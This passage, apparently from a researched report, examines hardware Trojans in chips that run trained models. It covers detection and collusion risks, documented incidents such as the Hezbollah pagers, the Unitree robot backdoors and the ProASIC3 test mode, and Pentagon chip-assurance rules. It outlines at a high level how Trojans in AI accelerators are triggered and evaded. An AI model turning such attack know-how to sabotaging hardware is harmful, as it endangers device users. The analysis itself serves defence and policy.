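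Dubrova and colleagues consider this kind of duplication too expensive for small devices. Three accelerators in a drone would use about three times the energy of one and add weight. Voting also does nothing about a Trojan that leaks the weights while giving correct answers. With a trained model, the voting circuit has to tolerate rounding differences between the processors.

Another option is to scramble data before it reaches an untrusted part, so that the trigger values never arrive. This suits a memory chip, which only has to store what it receives. An accelerator has to multiply the original values, so ordinary scrambling would ruin its results.

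Hasan and colleagues regard monitoring as an extra layer and prefer to find Trojans before a chip goes into a product. An alarm after the first wrong answer may still be soon enough for a camera, but probably not for an attack drone in its last seconds of flight.

### Why several checks can fail together

Each method misses something, so using several lowers the risk, but less so if their failures are related. Suppose three companies check a chip and each has a 10% chance of missing a Trojan. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. A 1% chance that the three are working together to hide it raises that figure to about 1.1%.

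In a June 2025 paper for NIST, Rekhi and colleagues examined this kind of collusion. They treat testing as a stage that itself needs protection, because a compromised tester can let infected chips through. They also argue that a larger conspiracy can insert more Trojans, which makes it more likely that at least one goes undetected. They rank a designer working with the company that combines the circuit blocks as more dangerous than a designer working with the manufacturer, so a buyer who pays for a second check of the manufacturer may be checking the less dangerous partner.

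Imaging and functional tests can both miss a Trojan that the designer put in the layout file, even when the people running them are honest. Imaging compares the silicon with that file, so the laboratory will correctly report a perfect match. The company that writes the functional tests usually works from the same design, and its simulation may treat the Trojan's behaviour as normal. Both Puschner and colleagues and the 2026 study of look-alike cells assumed that the layout was clean when it left the designer. This is a large assumption, because Rekhi and colleagues rate the designer as the party best able to insert a Trojan.

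It would be better to combine checks that draw on evidence from different sources. One laboratory could examine the design code, another could photograph chips bought from ordinary shops, and the device maker could compare the finished product's outputs with those of its own copy of the model. None of them should get its reference material from the company it is checking.

### What each buyer can find out

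A phone maker that designs its own processor can search its design code for known Trojans, prove that certain secrets never reach certain outputs, leave out look-alike cells and compare tens of millions of the model's answers with those of a software copy. These checks would give it good evidence against crude tampering and familiar Trojans, but not against a carefully chosen trigger inside a block that another company supplied in sealed form. Imaging would help less than the 2023 results suggest, because those stop at 28 nanometres and phones have used 7-nanometre processors since 2018. A phone maker that buys finished processors has to rely on the chip company for any check that requires design files.

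A defence programme can destroy more samples and wait longer for results. For a custom chip made on an older process, such as 90 nanometres, it can combine analysis of the design with imaging of nearly every cell, and get strong evidence that the foundry added nothing. Most of the chips it buys are commercial, though. For a GPU module without design files, it can test the module's behaviour, take samples apart to see whether they match, and run critical calculations on a second type of processor. Matching samples would be some evidence against tampering with individual deliveries, but the comparison would not reveal a Trojan in the common design, because every sample would contain it.

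An ordinary buyer can confirm that a device works on the day they try it. A household won't put a security camera's processor through 36 hours of electron microscopy, which would destroy it. Households rely instead on the maker's own checks and on independent researchers, whose findings apply to a household's camera only if its chip is the same as the one they examined.

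## What real incidents and allegations show

Independent researchers have found ways to hack robots that anyone can buy, and investigators have found counterfeit chips in military aircraft. But none of the best-documented cases involves a hardware Trojan. The evidence that someone altered a chip, or added one to a circuit board, is weaker or disputed.

| Case | What outsiders have to go on | Step involved | Did someone tamper with a chip? |
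| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfeit parts in US military equipment | Parts, test reports and purchase records | Distribution | No sign of it; sellers passed off fakes |
| Exploding pagers and walkie-talkies, 2024 | The devices, the casualties and former agents' accounts | Manufacture of the whole device | No; the explosive was in the battery |
| Unitree robots, 2025 | Demonstrations and the maker's replies | Firmware and an online service | No |
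| ProASIC3 FPGA, 2012 | A published experiment and the maker's response | Chip design | The function exists; its purpose is disputed |
| Supermicro servers, 2018 | Mostly unnamed sources | Circuit-board assembly | Alleged; no extra chip made public |
| Power inverters, 2025 | Unnamed sources | Device assembly | Alleged extra radios |
| Nvidia H20, 2025 | A regulator's notice | Chip design | Alleged; Nvidia denies it |

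### Counterfeit chips in military equipment

Counterfeiting is normally fraud rather than sabotage. Counterfeiters typically take old chips from discarded circuit boards, change the markings and sell them as new. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) spent a year investigating this trade and identified about 1,800 cases in the US defence supply chain, involving more than a million suspect parts. Some were in mission computers for the THAAD missile-defence system. One company in Shenzhen had supplied about 84,000 suspect parts, including some for a collision-avoidance system intended for the Global Hawk surveillance drone.

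The committee traced more than 100 cases back through the supply chain, and over 70% of the suspect parts came from China. Britain and Canada were the next most common sources, sometimes because companies there had resold Chinese parts. China refused visas to the committee's staff.

Long chains of distributors made the fraud easy. Parts for one Navy helicopter changed hands five times before a Raytheon subcontractor bought them, and neither Raytheon nor the Pentagon knew where they had come from. In all three cases the committee studied in depth, the Pentagon did not know about the counterfeits until the investigation. Testing was also often weak. A supplier in China picked 18 memory chips for a distributor to test, and after those passed, the defence contractor L-3 bought more than 10,000. L-3's rules at the time did not require an independent laboratory to test the rest.

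This is strong evidence that unknown sellers could get chips into weapons, but the evidence of harm is weaker. The Missile Defense Agency said that if the suspect parts in a THAAD missile's mission computer had failed, the missile would probably have failed too, but it did not report such a failure. None of the committee's eight conclusions mentions a hidden function in a chip.

ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts from across the electronics industry, counted 748 such parts in 2025, according to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*. The 2024 count was 1,055, which Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* describes as the highest since 2015. But 248 of the 2024 parts came from a single batch reported by the US government, and without that batch the fall in 2025 would have been only 7.4%.

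The ERAI figures cover civilian and military parts together. About 69% of the parts reported in 2025 were suspected counterfeits. The total also depends on who reports. Independent distributors and test laboratories made up 80% of the organisations reporting in 2025, while original chip and component makers made up 4%.

Among the suspected counterfeits, 24% had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one. The second figure is lower partly because ERAI puts parts that fail an electrical test but show no other sign of counterfeiting in a different category. Even so, a buyer who relied on electrical tests alone would have accepted many of these parts.

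Programmable logic, which includes FPGAs, was the most frequently reported type of part, and counterfeiters targeted Xilinx more than any other brand. Warnecke and colleagues ran their stop-sign attack on a Xilinx FPGA, so counterfeiters already target a brand whose chips can run trained models. Akhoundov thinks high-end AI components are harder to fake because they are complex and tightly regulated.

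### Explosives in pagers and walkie-talkies

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded almost simultaneously, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to a Reuters investigation carried in The Times of Israel's *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers*.

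Israel had neither confirmed nor denied a role when that article appeared. Two retired agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later described the operation in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*. They said Mossad had made the pagers itself and used shell companies to obtain a licence from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese brand. Gold Apollo's chairman says he knew nothing about the explosives. Mossad also hired a saleswoman Hezbollah already trusted, who did not know she was working for Mossad.

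Hezbollah inspected the pagers when they arrived in February 2024 by putting them through airport security scanners. The scanners raised no alarm because the explosive charge and its detonator contained no metal. Hezbollah later noticed that the batteries ran down too quickly, but it was still handing out pagers hours before the attack.

The operation shows that a state can sell sabotaged electronics to a suspicious buyer. It is weaker evidence about processors, because Mossad controlled the whole product and did not have to hide a change from another company's engineers. One of the former agents also said that when other customers asked for the pager, Mossad quoted them a high price and never supplied it. Independent researchers therefore could not buy and open one, although they can do this with a phone or a household robot.

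### Remote access to Unitree robots

Unitree is a Chinese company whose robot dogs and humanoids are popular with universities because they are relatively cheap. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that its Go1 robot dog came with a remote-access service that owners did not know about. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), anyone who found the web interface could see the robots' locations and watch live video from those online. If the owner had not changed the default password, an intruder could also take control of the robot. Makris and Finisterre confirmed the flaw on each other's robots.

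Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for an outside company's service, that it had since shut the service down, and that newer models were unaffected. It also said such services were common in robots. The chairman of the US House committee on China, John Moolenaar, described the flaw as intentional. Makris told Axios that he could not tell whether Unitree had meant to spy on customers or had programmed the robot badly.

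A second flaw, in the Bluetooth connection used to set up Wi-Fi, affected the newer Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. It gave a nearby attacker complete control, and an infected robot could infect others in range, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025. In July the company told them a fix might take years, according to the disclosure record *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). The researchers published their findings in September. Nine days later Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them to customers.

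Paganini (2026) reported in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, took over a G1 through different flaws and warned that an intruder could replace the image-recognition models on board.

These are the cases most relevant to trained models in consumer devices, and outsiders can reproduce them. They involve software that Unitree wrote or installed, so a perfect chip would not have prevented them.

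### A hidden test mode in a military-grade FPGA

The American company Actel, which later became part of Microsemi, developed and sold the ProASIC3, an FPGA for military and industrial use. Actel said that nobody could read a customer's configuration file back out of the chip. If a drone ran its model on such an FPGA, reading the file could expose the model.

Skorobogatov and Woods challenged this claim in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012). They sent undocumented commands to the chip's test port and measured its power use as it responded. Some hidden functions required a secret key, which they extracted from the measurements in 32 hours; they estimated that standard equipment would have needed 2,000 years. The key opened a factory test mode, and after further work on the chip's control settings they could read the configuration. Because the function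 was in the silicon, no update could remove it.

Microsemi said it had not designed any feature that would let someone bypass a customer's security, according to New Electronics. It described an internal test mode that customers could enter only with a passcode. SecurityWeek reported that Microsemi also said it checked shipped chips to make sure this mode was disabled. That claim raised doubts about what kind of chip the researchers had tested.

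Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi later reviewed the findings and confirmed that the researchers had found the factory test interface. If he is right, the two sides agree that the interface exists but disagree about whether to call it a backdoor. Skorobogatov and Woods call it one because it gave access to protected data, which an ordinary test command should not do.

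Many blogs blamed China after an early draft leaked in May 2012, but Skorobogatov and Woods say they never did. In their conference slides, they instead suggest that the chip's designers added the function, since they found traces of it in Actel's own design software. They also acknowledge in the slides that an outsider cannot tell a Trojan from a backdoor or a forgotten test feature by examining the chip. Skorobogatov and Woods also stood to gain from attention, as they had written to governments in 2011 asking for more funding for their scanning technique, which belonged to Woods's company.

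Amgain and colleagues list silicon backdoors in military-grade FPGAs among the documented cases that make their own attack plausible. The ProASIC3 findings support part of that argument, because they show that a secret function can stay in a widely used chip for years, but they do not show that an adversary put it there. Hardware assurance also covers known vulnerabilities, so a defence buyer would have to deal with the chip's test mode whether or not an adversary added it.

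### Bloomberg's report on Supermicro

In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that the Chinese government had planted tiny spy chips on server boards from Supermicro, a Californian company. It cited 17 sources and said the chips targeted more than 30 American organisations, including Apple and Amazon, according to SecurityWeek's *UK, US Security Agencies Deny Investigating Chinese Spy Chips*. An attacker would have added the chips during board assembly, the step at which Areno warned of look-alike components.

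Apple, Amazon, Supermicro and the NSA denied the story. Supermicro hired an outside firm to test a sample of its boards, including the type pictured in the article and some bought by companies that Bloomberg had named. The firm found no malicious hardware (Supermicro, 2018). This is evidence against a widespread attack, but Supermicro did not name the firm, and a sample could miss a few boards altered for particular customers.

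In February 2021, Bloomberg published a second article alleging secret US investigations of Supermicro. According to Supermicro (2021), the NSA said it could not confirm that the alleged incident had occurred. The company also said that no government agency had contacted it about any such investigation.

Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, thought some kind of espionage might have taken place but found the sourcing too anonymous and indirect to tell what kind. Bloomberg had not retracted the first article, and nobody had produced one of the chips. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, had concluded that the story was probably false. He argued that if someone had added chips to large numbers of boards, a photograph would have appeared by then.

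The lack of a photograph is stronger evidence against the Supermicro allegation than it would be against an alleged Trojan inside a processor. An engineer can find an extra component by comparing two circuit boards under a microscope, and thousands of companies own Supermicro boards. Schneier's argument is weaker if the attackers altered only a handful of boards.

### Radios in inverters and the dispute over the H20

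A power inverter connects solar panels or batteries to the electricity grid. In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters. Its two sources were anonymous and did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found.

An undocumented radio could let someone send commands without passing through an electricity company's firewall. It could also be innocent, since a manufacturer might fit a radio for remote maintenance, or use one circuit board for several products and leave the radio unused in some of them. Part numbers and a recording of the radio's transmissions would help to establish its purpose.

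The US barred new foreign-made inverters in July 2026 because officials feared a hostile power could spy through them or switch them off (Constantin, 2026, *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears*). The ban covers inverters with ordinary, advertised connections, so the fear does not depend on hidden radios.

China has made a similar accusation against an American chip. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI accelerator made for the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

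The regulator's notice relied on statements from the United States. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it cites US lawmakers who wanted exported chips to include location tracking, and unnamed American experts who had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. The lawmakers' proposal was apparently the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025).

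A proposal to add a function to future chips is not evidence that the H20 already has it. Nvidia's denial does not settle the question either, because outsiders without the design files have no good way to check it. To give its accusation more weight, China would need to publish a test that other laboratories could repeat on their own H20s.

If the bill passed, a location tracker would help the US government find smuggled chips, but a Chinese buyer would see it as a feature an adversary had put there, even if Nvidia described it fully in the manual.

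### Has anyone found a Trojan in an AI accelerator?

The H20 is the only AI accelerator among these cases, and the accusation against it came without a published technical finding. In October 2025, Amgain and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had observed widespread incidents. That wording allows for isolated cases, but the two examples of silicon backdoors they cite, the military-grade FPGAs and some secure-boot modules, are not AI accelerators.

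*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026), a news article published on 30 November, argues that companies should check the chips beneath their AI models, without citing a confirmed Trojan. Its leading examples are GPU memory faults, firmware bypasses and counterfeit chips. This is consistent with what Amgain and colleagues wrote a year earlier, but the article is not a survey of incidents, and a government that found a Trojan in one of its own weapons might keep the discovery secret.

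### Cheaper ways in

One explanation for the lack of confirmed Trojans is that attackers have easier options. Schneier argued this about the Supermicro story, saying there are simpler, more effective and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor in network equipment. The Unitree cases support him because none of them required access to a design company or a foundry. Makris and Finisterre found the Go1 service while tinkering with their own robots, and Laflamme needed about three months and a $20,000 humanoid to take over a G1.

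Software flaws are also easier to pass off as mistakes, as Makris's uncertainty about Unitree's intentions shows. A working Trojan circuit with a rare trigger and a harmful payload would leave much less doubt that it was deliberate. A spy agency that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to prefer a flaw that looks like bad programming.

Even Mossad, with more than ten years and a large budget, relied mainly on deception, such as shell companies and false advertising, and the devices it made were simple.

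However, this reasoning depends on the target. Robots are easy to attack through software because they have a radio and an internet connection. If a weapon has neither and accepts only signed updates, the attacker loses these easy routes, and altering the chip becomes more attractive. A government that already controls a chip designer would also get access much more easily than a criminal would. As makers make their software more secure, some attackers may turn to hardware.

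### Why finding nothing may mean little

Another explanation is that very few people look inside chips, and those who do can miss a Trojan. How much a clean record should reassure a buyer depends on how likely the inspections were to find a Trojan if there was one. Suppose the buyer initially thinks there is a probability p that a certain chip contains a Trojan, and that existing checks would have found it with probability d. After the checks find nothing, the probability becomes

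p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the probability of a Trojan was 10% before the checks, and the checks had a 1% chance of finding one that was there, a clean result lowers the probability only to 9.9%. If they had a 90% chance, it falls to 1.1%. The 10%, 1% and 90% figures are invented, but they show why two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same lack of incidents.

The Senate inquiry suggests that d can be low, because the Pentagon had missed fakes crude enough for investigators to identify. Companies apparently did not report most of the 1,800 cases to the Pentagon or the police. A well-made Trojan would be harder to recognise than a relabelled chip, and a contractor that found one would have a stronger commercial reason not to report it.

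A state might also keep a Trojan inactive until a war. The former Mossad agents said the walkie-talkies lay dormant for ten years, during which Hezbollah bought more than 16,000 of them. Someone who looked only for attacks during that decade would have concluded that the radios were safe.

Waiting has drawbacks, though. Mossad set off the pagers when it did because Hezbollah seemed to be growing suspicious. A Trojan in a mass-produced chip would be at greater risk of discovery, since its maker could not choose the customers, and a single discovery could ruin the company that sold it. Chips also go out of service, and few attack drones would last that long. The attacker would also need a way to activate many chips at the right moment, such as a radio signal, a date or an input that appears only in combat.

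The argument that an attacker is saving an attack for war can become impossible to refute, because its supporters can treat every year without an attack as further preparation. It is most convincing for equipment that stays in service for decades and that the attacker knows a particular army will buy. For household cameras and robots, easier methods of attack explain much more of what has happened.

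### Evidence that would help to decide

A large inspection programme could give the sceptics of hardware attacks much better support. Inspectors would choose accelerator designs at random from those in use, rather than picking the ones they already suspected. They would also plant test Trojans to measure how often they missed one, much as Puschner and colleagues did in their experiment with altered layouts. If they examined n designs, would catch a real Trojan with probability d and found none, they could say with 95% confidence that the share of designs with a Trojan was below roughly

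3 / (n × d)

For 300 designs and a 90% detection rate, the limit is about 1.1%. The calculation counts designs because all copies of a chip are made from the same masks. It would not cover tampering with individual deliveries, and the limit would be too low if the planted Trojans were easier to find than real ones.

If leaked documents or court cases showed that intelligence agencies with access to a chip designer had still chosen to attack through firmware, that would also be good evidence that they considered tampering with chips a poor method. No tampering has been reported in the Nvidia boards recovered from Russian weapons, but this is weaker evidence because the investigators were mainly identifying the parts and tracing their origin, and had no evident reason to search the circuits for a Trojan.

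One confirmed case would greatly strengthen the view that people plant hardware trojans in chips, and would shift the debate to how often they do it. To confirm a case, the finders would have to publish the trigger and the payload, and a second laboratory would have to reproduce the effect on chips from the same batch. The finders would also need design files or internal messages to establish intent, as the ProASIC3 dispute showed.

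If devices from several manufacturers failed within the same hour in wartime and had only their processor in common, a Trojan would be a serious possibility even before anyone had found the circuit. Investigators would still have to rule out jamming, a faulty update and an ordinary design bug. They would need surviving devices and records of which chip was in each, but in the cases the Senate committee examined, the Pentagon often did not know where its chips had come from.

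## How the Pentagon decides whether to trust a chip

No test can fully establish that a chip is trustworthy, so the Pentagon also judges the companies that make it. For two decades its main rule for custom chips has been to buy from approved suppliers. That rule limited the Pentagon's access to the most advanced factories, and since 2020 officials have been developing an alternative that relies on production data and test results.

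### Accrediting the supplier

In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defence secretary, called for a strategy to secure trustworthy chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. The Pentagon and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry programme a year later, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Pentagon eventually signed a ten-year contract with IBM. In 2014 IBM agreed to transfer its chip business to GlobalFoundries, a contract manufacturer, and paid it $1.5 billion to take the business. GlobalFoundries now runs the programme's production.

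The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency in California, decides which companies count as trusted. It accredits designers, testers and distributors as well as factories, and reviews each accreditation every year. The decision depends on the integrity of a company's people and processes, under the definition in the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025). An accredited factory can make chips from secret designs on a commercial production line, with extra controls that keep the design files from anyone without clearance.

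These controls do more for secrecy than for integrity. In 2023 a panel of 27 experts led by Victoria Coleman, the Air Force's chief scientist, reviewed the programme for Congress. According to the panel's report, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023), the programme relies on the unchecked assumption that a factory's normal good practice prevents tampering. The panel thought it was reasonable to believe that cleared staff had not sabotaged a chip, but impossible to prove it. An accredited foundry could also manufacture a Trojan already in the customer's layout, without any lapse by its own staff.

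Earlier versions of Instruction 5200.44, a Department of Defense policy on protecting critical functions, required programmes to use accredited suppliers for some chips. The rule covered any chip designed, made or tailored for a specific military purpose, if the chip was going into a national security system or certain other important systems. It did not cover commercial chips, so most of the chips the Pentagon buys never pass through the trusted supply chain.

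### Why accredited factories fell behind

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) reports two reasons officials gave for the programme's limited reach. First, leading-edge factories have to recruit worldwide to find engineers with the rare skills they need, which conflicts with the programme's restrictions on staff, and no such factory had accreditation. Second, commercial pressure left the accredited factories with increasingly obsolete processes.

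The other reason was that the policy had not kept up with chip design. A modern chip can leave the factory without its most sensitive functions, which the customer then programs into it. The factory's workers never see those functions, so there is less reason to require them to have clearances.

GlobalFoundries obtained accreditation for a 12-nanometre process in March 2023, a large improvement on the earlier 90-nanometre limit. Coleman's panel found no plan to accredit any more advanced process.

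The Air Force planned new GPS receivers that would resist jamming, but they needed a custom chip that no accredited supplier could make. Senior officials refused to exempt the programme from the requirement to use one. The programme's staff then wrote their own analysis of the threats and the protections they would use. The Pentagon approved this approach as a pilot, but getting access to the technology took more than two years.

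Export law was another obstacle, because the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) restrict which foreigners can see the designs of military chips, including engineers who work in a factory. In 2019 the State Department clarified that a chip falls outside these restrictions if nobody has yet programmed its military functions. The GPS contractors obtained rulings that their chips qualified.

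A trained model suits this arrangement well because the customer can load the weights after manufacture. However, the Trusted Foundry programme concentrates on an earlier stage.

### Using data from the factory

In May 2020 the Pentagon's director of research and engineering for modernisation told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed. Officials called its replacement "zero trust", meaning that buyers would assume nothing was safe until someone had validated it. For custom chips, the officials proposed a method called quantifiable assurance.

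A programme using the method would analyse the possible attacks on its chip and estimate the risk from each. It would then choose protections and justify any remaining risk. Specialists from the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a network of Pentagon laboratories that includes the NSA's, would check whether the analysis and the plan were complete and correct.

Much of the evidence would come from records that factories already keep for quality control. Coleman gives several examples. If a batch of wafers waits longer than expected between two steps, somebody may have had time to tamper with it. If the factory processed the batch differently from others, the buyer can ask why. A count of the wafers started, scrapped and delivered can show whether the factory made extra chips to sell. At the design stage, engineers can arrange the layout to prevent someone from inserting a Trojan or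 to make one easier to detect.

The buyer still has to trust the records, most of which come from the company being examined. A recorded delay could have an innocent cause, and a dishonest manager could delete it from the log. Older factories with little automation also produce few useful records, so the panel expected the method to work best in the modern plants that the accreditation rules had excluded.

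A pilot called Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes, or RAMP, tried the method on three chips. Two design teams used three sets of design software and two foundries, and everyone delivered the data the government had requested. The reviewers found inconsistencies, gaps and some vulnerabilities that had gone undetected. They also found that companies reported the data by hand and in different forms, and that persuading them to share proprietary information was a major barrier. The pilot covered only the lowest of the Pentagon's three assurance levels and left out packaging.

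The GPS programme had similar trouble with third-party IP. Its contracts required vendors to provide all their design information, but confidentiality agreements and data rights kept some critical circuit blocks out of the files. Without those blocks, the government had limited ability to rebuild the design and verify it independently, or to look for any Trojan a vendor might have hidden in them.

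### What three reviews concluded

The DoD Inspector General examined the transition in 2022 and found it behind schedule. Congress had required the Pentagon to set supply-chain security standards for chips by 1 January 2021, but the Pentagon missed the deadline. Officials blamed the pandemic, staff turnover and the difficulty of writing new procedures. They had wanted the NSA to help lead the work, but in April 2021 the agency declined because it could not expand quickly enough.

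Senior officials also disputed the report's premise. The deputy under secretary for research and engineering argued that nobody could plan a transition until the new method had been shown to give the required protection, and complained that the Inspector General had misrepresented how well trusted foundries worked. Two years earlier, the same office's modernisation director had declared the trusted-foundry model a failure. The Inspector General denied taking a position in the report on which method was better, and said the office's own documents had described a plan to replace "outdated security protocols".

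A congressional committee worried that the demand for proof would be "an insurmountable hurdle" and ordered the review that Coleman led. The worry was reasonable, because the Pentagon wanted evidence that the new method was at least as good as the Trusted Foundry programme, and no one had measured how much tampering that programme prevented.

Coleman's panel rejected the choice between the two methods because the most sensitive chips need both. Trusted Foundry depends on people and mainly protects secrets, while the new method, quantifiable assurance, depends on data and mainly protects integrity. The panel also disliked the name "quantifiable assurance" because it concluded that nobody can measure assurance as a number, and that evaluators can only weigh evidence and make a judgement.

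The panel rated the risk at each stage of a custom chip's life, taking existing protections into account.

| Stage | Risk that someone alters the chip | Risk that secrets leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | High | Depends on the programme |
| Checking the design | Medium to high | Depends on the programme |
| Making the masks | Medium to low | Low |
| Making the wafers | Medium to low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium to high |
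| Testing the finished chip | High | Medium to high |
| Configuring and programming | High | Depends on the programme |

By this assessment, the Pentagon had put most of its effort into the safest stages. MeriTalk reported that the panel recommended spending more on quantifiable assurance and less on the Trusted Foundry programme.

These ratings are expert judgements, as are the collusion scores of Rekhi and colleagues, who also considered the designer more dangerous than the factory. The panel thought that an adversary would find it extremely difficult to alter a chip in an advanced factory without detection, but cited no experiment testing this. Some of its members came from the semiconductor industry, which would benefit from lighter rules for factories. Still, two groups using different methods reached similar conclusions about design, which makes it hard to defend a policy that concentrates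 on factories.

The panel was also unimpressed with the effort behind the new method. The Pentagon had requested $243.2 million for secure design and quantifiable assurance in fiscal year 2022, but figures given to the panel showed that the pilot programmes had the equivalent of fewer than four full-time staff. The panel could not work out the total resources. The plans also left out commercial off-the-shelf chips.

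In 2024 the National Academies said the Pentagon was three years behind the requirements Congress had set. They urged it to move faster and proposed that, once an evidence-based system was in place, programme managers be allowed to obtain chips without further review. That would get new processors into weapons sooner, but an error in the system would affect many programmes before anyone noticed. The National Academies also proposed a central team of experts in chip design and hardware security, because a manager without that expertise would struggle to judge a supplier's evidence.

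### The rules since 2025

Department of Defense Instruction 5200.50, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics*, took effect on 27 June 2025. It replaces the word "quantifiable" with references to evidence-based assurance, which it defines as justified confidence that comes from a logical evaluation of evidence supported by data.

The heads of the armed services and defence agencies can now meet their needs in one or more of three ways:

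- They can buy from an accredited supplier.
- They can use evidence-based assurance, which takes account of how the programme manages third-party IP, the chip's security features, test results, precautions against counterfeits and whether the supplier has accreditation.
- They can approve a risk-based method of their own after considering the factors in Instruction 5200.44.

Programmes have less choice with custom chips. Instruction 5200.50 still directs them to use accredited suppliers "when available" and in accordance with Instruction 5200.44, which the Pentagon reissued in February 2024. Rambus reports that the NSA interprets the policy the same way in its 2026 guidance, which requires programmes to use accredited suppliers and processes unless they request a waiver.

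A programme that designs its own accelerator should therefore look for an accredited factory first. If it needs a more advanced process than accredited factories offer, it can seek a waiver and gather other evidence. A programme that buys an Nvidia Jetson module is buying a commercial product, so it can go straight to evidence-based assurance or an approved risk-based method.

The new instruction reflects more realistically where chips come from, but it sets no minimum amount of evidence. Two programmes could buy the same module, one after months of laboratory tests and the other after a review of paperwork, and both could call the result evidence-based. Much will depend on the more detailed criteria that DMEA must establish under the instruction. The risk-based option allows even more discretion, since the official who wants the equipment and the person who accepts the risk may belong to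 the same service.

### The three Levels of Assurance

The NSA's guidance helps programmes decide how much protection a custom chip needs. It sets three Levels of Assurance (LoAs), and a chip's level depends on what would happen if the whole system failed or an adversary subverted it. Instruction 5200.50 does not mention these levels.

| Level | If the system fails | If an adversary subverts it |
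| --- | --- | --- |
| LoA1 | The government loses a meaningful capability, but essential operations continue | Harm to US personnel, property or interests |
| LoA2 | The consequences are grave, but backups exist and the failure does not spread across many systems | Serious harm |
| LoA3 | Essential operations stop, the failure may spread widely, and the government's survival may be at risk | Exceptionally grave harm |

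A senior acquisition official sets the level for the system. The programme then assesses how badly the failure of each critical component would affect the mission. The NSA combines the two as follows.

| System's level | Negligible effect | Partial but acceptable | Significant and unacceptable | Total mission failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoA1 | None | None | LoA1 | LoA1 |
| LoA2 | LoA1 | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA2 |
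| LoA3 | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA3 | LoA3 |

An important exception is that a component cannot have a lower level than another that trusts its messages or shares an unfiltered connection with it. The NSA gives the example of a simple part that distributes power. It may handle nothing sensitive, but an adversary who controlled it could still cause a catastrophe.

The level determines which attacks the programme has to guard against. The NSA describes an attack by five factors, three for what the adversary needs to carry it out and two for how useful it would be to them.

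| Factor | LoA1 | LoA2 also includes | LoA3 also includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | One available point, such as an internet-connected network or one US worker without a clearance | One difficult point, such as a cleared worker, or several available ones | Several difficult points |
| Technology | Public tools and published research | Techniques that are not yet available but carry little risk of failure | Anything that research suggests is feasible |
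| Investment | About six person-years or less | Up to 50 person-years | A national programme |
| Value of effect | Disables or subverts the system | Creates a weakness for later use | Degrades performance |
| Targetability | The attacker controls the effect and its timing | The attack reaches only some systems, and the attacker cannot choose which | The attacker has little control over the result |

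An attack belongs at LoA1 only if it fits all five descriptions in that column. Higher levels add attacks that cost more or achieve less, because only the most critical systems need protection against unlikely attacks.

Several published Trojans would qualify as LoA1 threats. In the HAMLOCK attack, for example, a hardware supplier edits the model and alters the chip. The NSA counts a foreign-owned company in the supply chain as one available point of access, and it treats published academic research as existing public technology. The attacker activates the Trojan with a pattern and so controls the timing. A small team could probably do the work in less than six person-years. But if the supplier were a small American office whose staff all had to cooperate, the same attack would move up to LoA2.

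The Trojan that Ahmed and colleagues put into an FPGA accelerator needed few resources and no knowledge of the model, and it started after the accelerator had processed a fixed number of pictures. The NSA classes an attack as "blind" if the adversary cannot control when it starts once the device is in use, and it places blind attacks at LoA3. A programme at LoA1 would therefore not have to consider this Trojan as a threat in its own right, although it could ruin every device at about the same time. Some LoA1 precautions might stop it anyway, since the NSA's FPGA guidance at that level covers an adversary who substitutes modified design software.

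The FPGA guidance does not treat changes to the design of a whole FPGA family as an LoA1 threat. An adversary who wanted to add a hidden function like the disputed one in the ProASIC3 would change the family's design.

### Grading the chip in a drone

A small reconnaissance drone might carry a custom image-recognition ASIC that marks possible vehicles on the operator's screen. If the drone fails, the unit loses its view of the area but can send another aircraft or use a different sensor, so LoA1 is a reasonable level for the system.

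If the recognition chip stops working, the operator can still search the video by eye. That is a partial but acceptable loss, so the chip has no level in the table. But in many small drones the chip shares a data connection with the flight computer, whose failure would end the mission. The flight computer is at LoA1, so without a filter between them the recognition chip has to meet LoA1 too.

If the same ASIC were in a weapon that selects its own targets, an adversary who controlled the chip could make the weapon ignore enemy vehicles or attack American ones. That could seriously harm US personnel, which points to LoA2 for the weapon. The chip is also at LoA2 because the weapon cannot work without it.

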